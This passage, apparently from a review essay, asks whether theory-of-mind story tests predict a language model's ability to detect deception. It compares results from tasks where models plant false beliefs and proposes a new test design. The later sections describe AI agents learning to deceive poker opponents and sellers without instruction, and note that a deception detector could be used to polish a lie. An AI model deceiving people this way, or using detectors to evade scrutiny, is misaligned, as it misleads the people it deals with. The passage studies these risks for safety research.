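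A receiver that ignores every message is hard to deceive, but it also can't benefit from honest messages. Any test of detection therefore needs both honest and dishonest messages, so that a model can't pass by ignoring them all.

Yan and her co-authors conclude that models fail to turn beliefs about others into action. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't separately test whether the receivers understood the signals. They tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, several of which hardly moved, and no people took part.

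### Whether story scores predict detection

There is good reason to think that story tests partly predict how well a model detects deception. To catch Anna in a lie, Ben may need to notice that she was in the room when the letter was moved, or that she was out when she claims to have heard something. Story tests require the same tracking of who saw and heard what. A model that loses track of this in a written story is unlikely to do better during a negotiation.

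However, keeping track of nested beliefs may not be the hard part of detecting manipulation. A story question usually reveals that there is something to work out, whereas a target of manipulation has to become suspicious first, then decide how far to trust each message and act on the answer. A target can also succeed by other means, as the receiver in Alon's game does.

The best evidence on stories and action comes from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a goal instead of a question. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It could send them both there, send Liam away and then move Ava. The model could direct characters and move objects but could not persuade anyone by talking. Some goals were second order, and some combined up to three such goals.

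GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, who had passed two simple practice tasks. People's results varied less between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about and asked the models questions about it. This allows a direct comparison. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

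| Model | All story questions right | Goal achieved by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The two weak models failed both at answering the story questions and at acting as participants. Among the other four, Gemini was the best at the questions and the worst at acting, and GPT-5 was the reverse. Four models are too few to show that better story scores go with worse acting, but a high story score didn't guarantee success as a participant.

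The link between individual acting tasks and their matching story questions was also modest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 69% of the acting tasks whose story questions it had got wrong, and 48% of those whose questions it had got right. GPT-5 failed 27% and 18%, respectively. It also completed 74 tasks after getting at least one of the matching questions wrong. Slater and his co-authors suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems posed as acting tasks.

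This study is about planting beliefs, though, and detecting a planted belief could be quite different. The characters go wherever the model sends them without questioning the reason.

Only two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took both HOPTOM and the Avalon test. The two models were almost level on HOPTOM's fourth-order questions when they answered directly, but Claude solved 18 of the Avalon games and DeepSeek solved 12. With answer choices, Claude was far ahead on HOPTOM too. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on which HOPTOM score one uses, and two models are too few to establish a correlation.

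A proper comparison would present the same lies to many models, both as stories and as games. In the story, the model reads about Anna, Ben and the letter and says where each of them thinks the letter is. In the game, the model plays Ben. It hears Anna's claim, can ask her one question or pay a small fee to check one place, and then has to open the desk or the safe. Anna would be honest in most games, and honestly mistaken in a few. Researchers would count how often Ben finds the letter, how often he pays for checks he didn't need, and how often he accuses an honest Anna. If models that did better on the story also found the letter more often, even among models of similar general ability, story tests would be worth using as a quick warning that a model may be easy to deceive.

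For now, it seems reasonable to treat very low story scores as a sign that a model may miss manipulation aimed at it, and high scores as weak evidence that it would notice. The low scores need to come from a fair test, because some models do better when acting in a situation than when answering questions about one.

### The same skill helps the deceiver

A model that can work out what Anna wants Ben to believe is also better equipped to manipulate people's beliefs itself. GPT-5 already succeeded at this in Slater's tasks, where many of the goals were to instill false beliefs. All the models did better when the goal was a true belief, which Slater and his co-authors call a positive signal. This is only mildly reassuring, because instilling a false belief takes more work, since the model has to hide something, and the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model, than for the others.

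*Readable Minds* (2026) tested language-model agents at poker, some with a memory of earlier hands and some without. Only the agents with memory built models of their opponents and used those models to deceive. They didn't need to know poker strategy to do this, though knowing it made their deception more precise. A target of deception would also want a memory of how the other player has played before.

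In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, simulated buyers reveal their preferences to a seller through their actions. When both sides had theory of mind, buyers learned to disguise their preferences, and sellers learned to distrust the buyers' behaviour. Both sides were only maximising their rewards, and nobody had told them to deceive.

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) counts advanced theory of mind as a safety risk. It warns of sophisticated deception by misaligned models and of threats to privacy, since models can infer a writer's age, education or income level even from anonymised text.

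Saad and his co-authors argue that their collection adds no new capability to deceive, because the theories behind it are already public and all the notes are written from the Investigator's side. They concede that a model could learn to imitate the labelled remarks. A working detector could help a deceiver more directly, since they could run it on several drafts of a lie and send the one it rated least suspicious.
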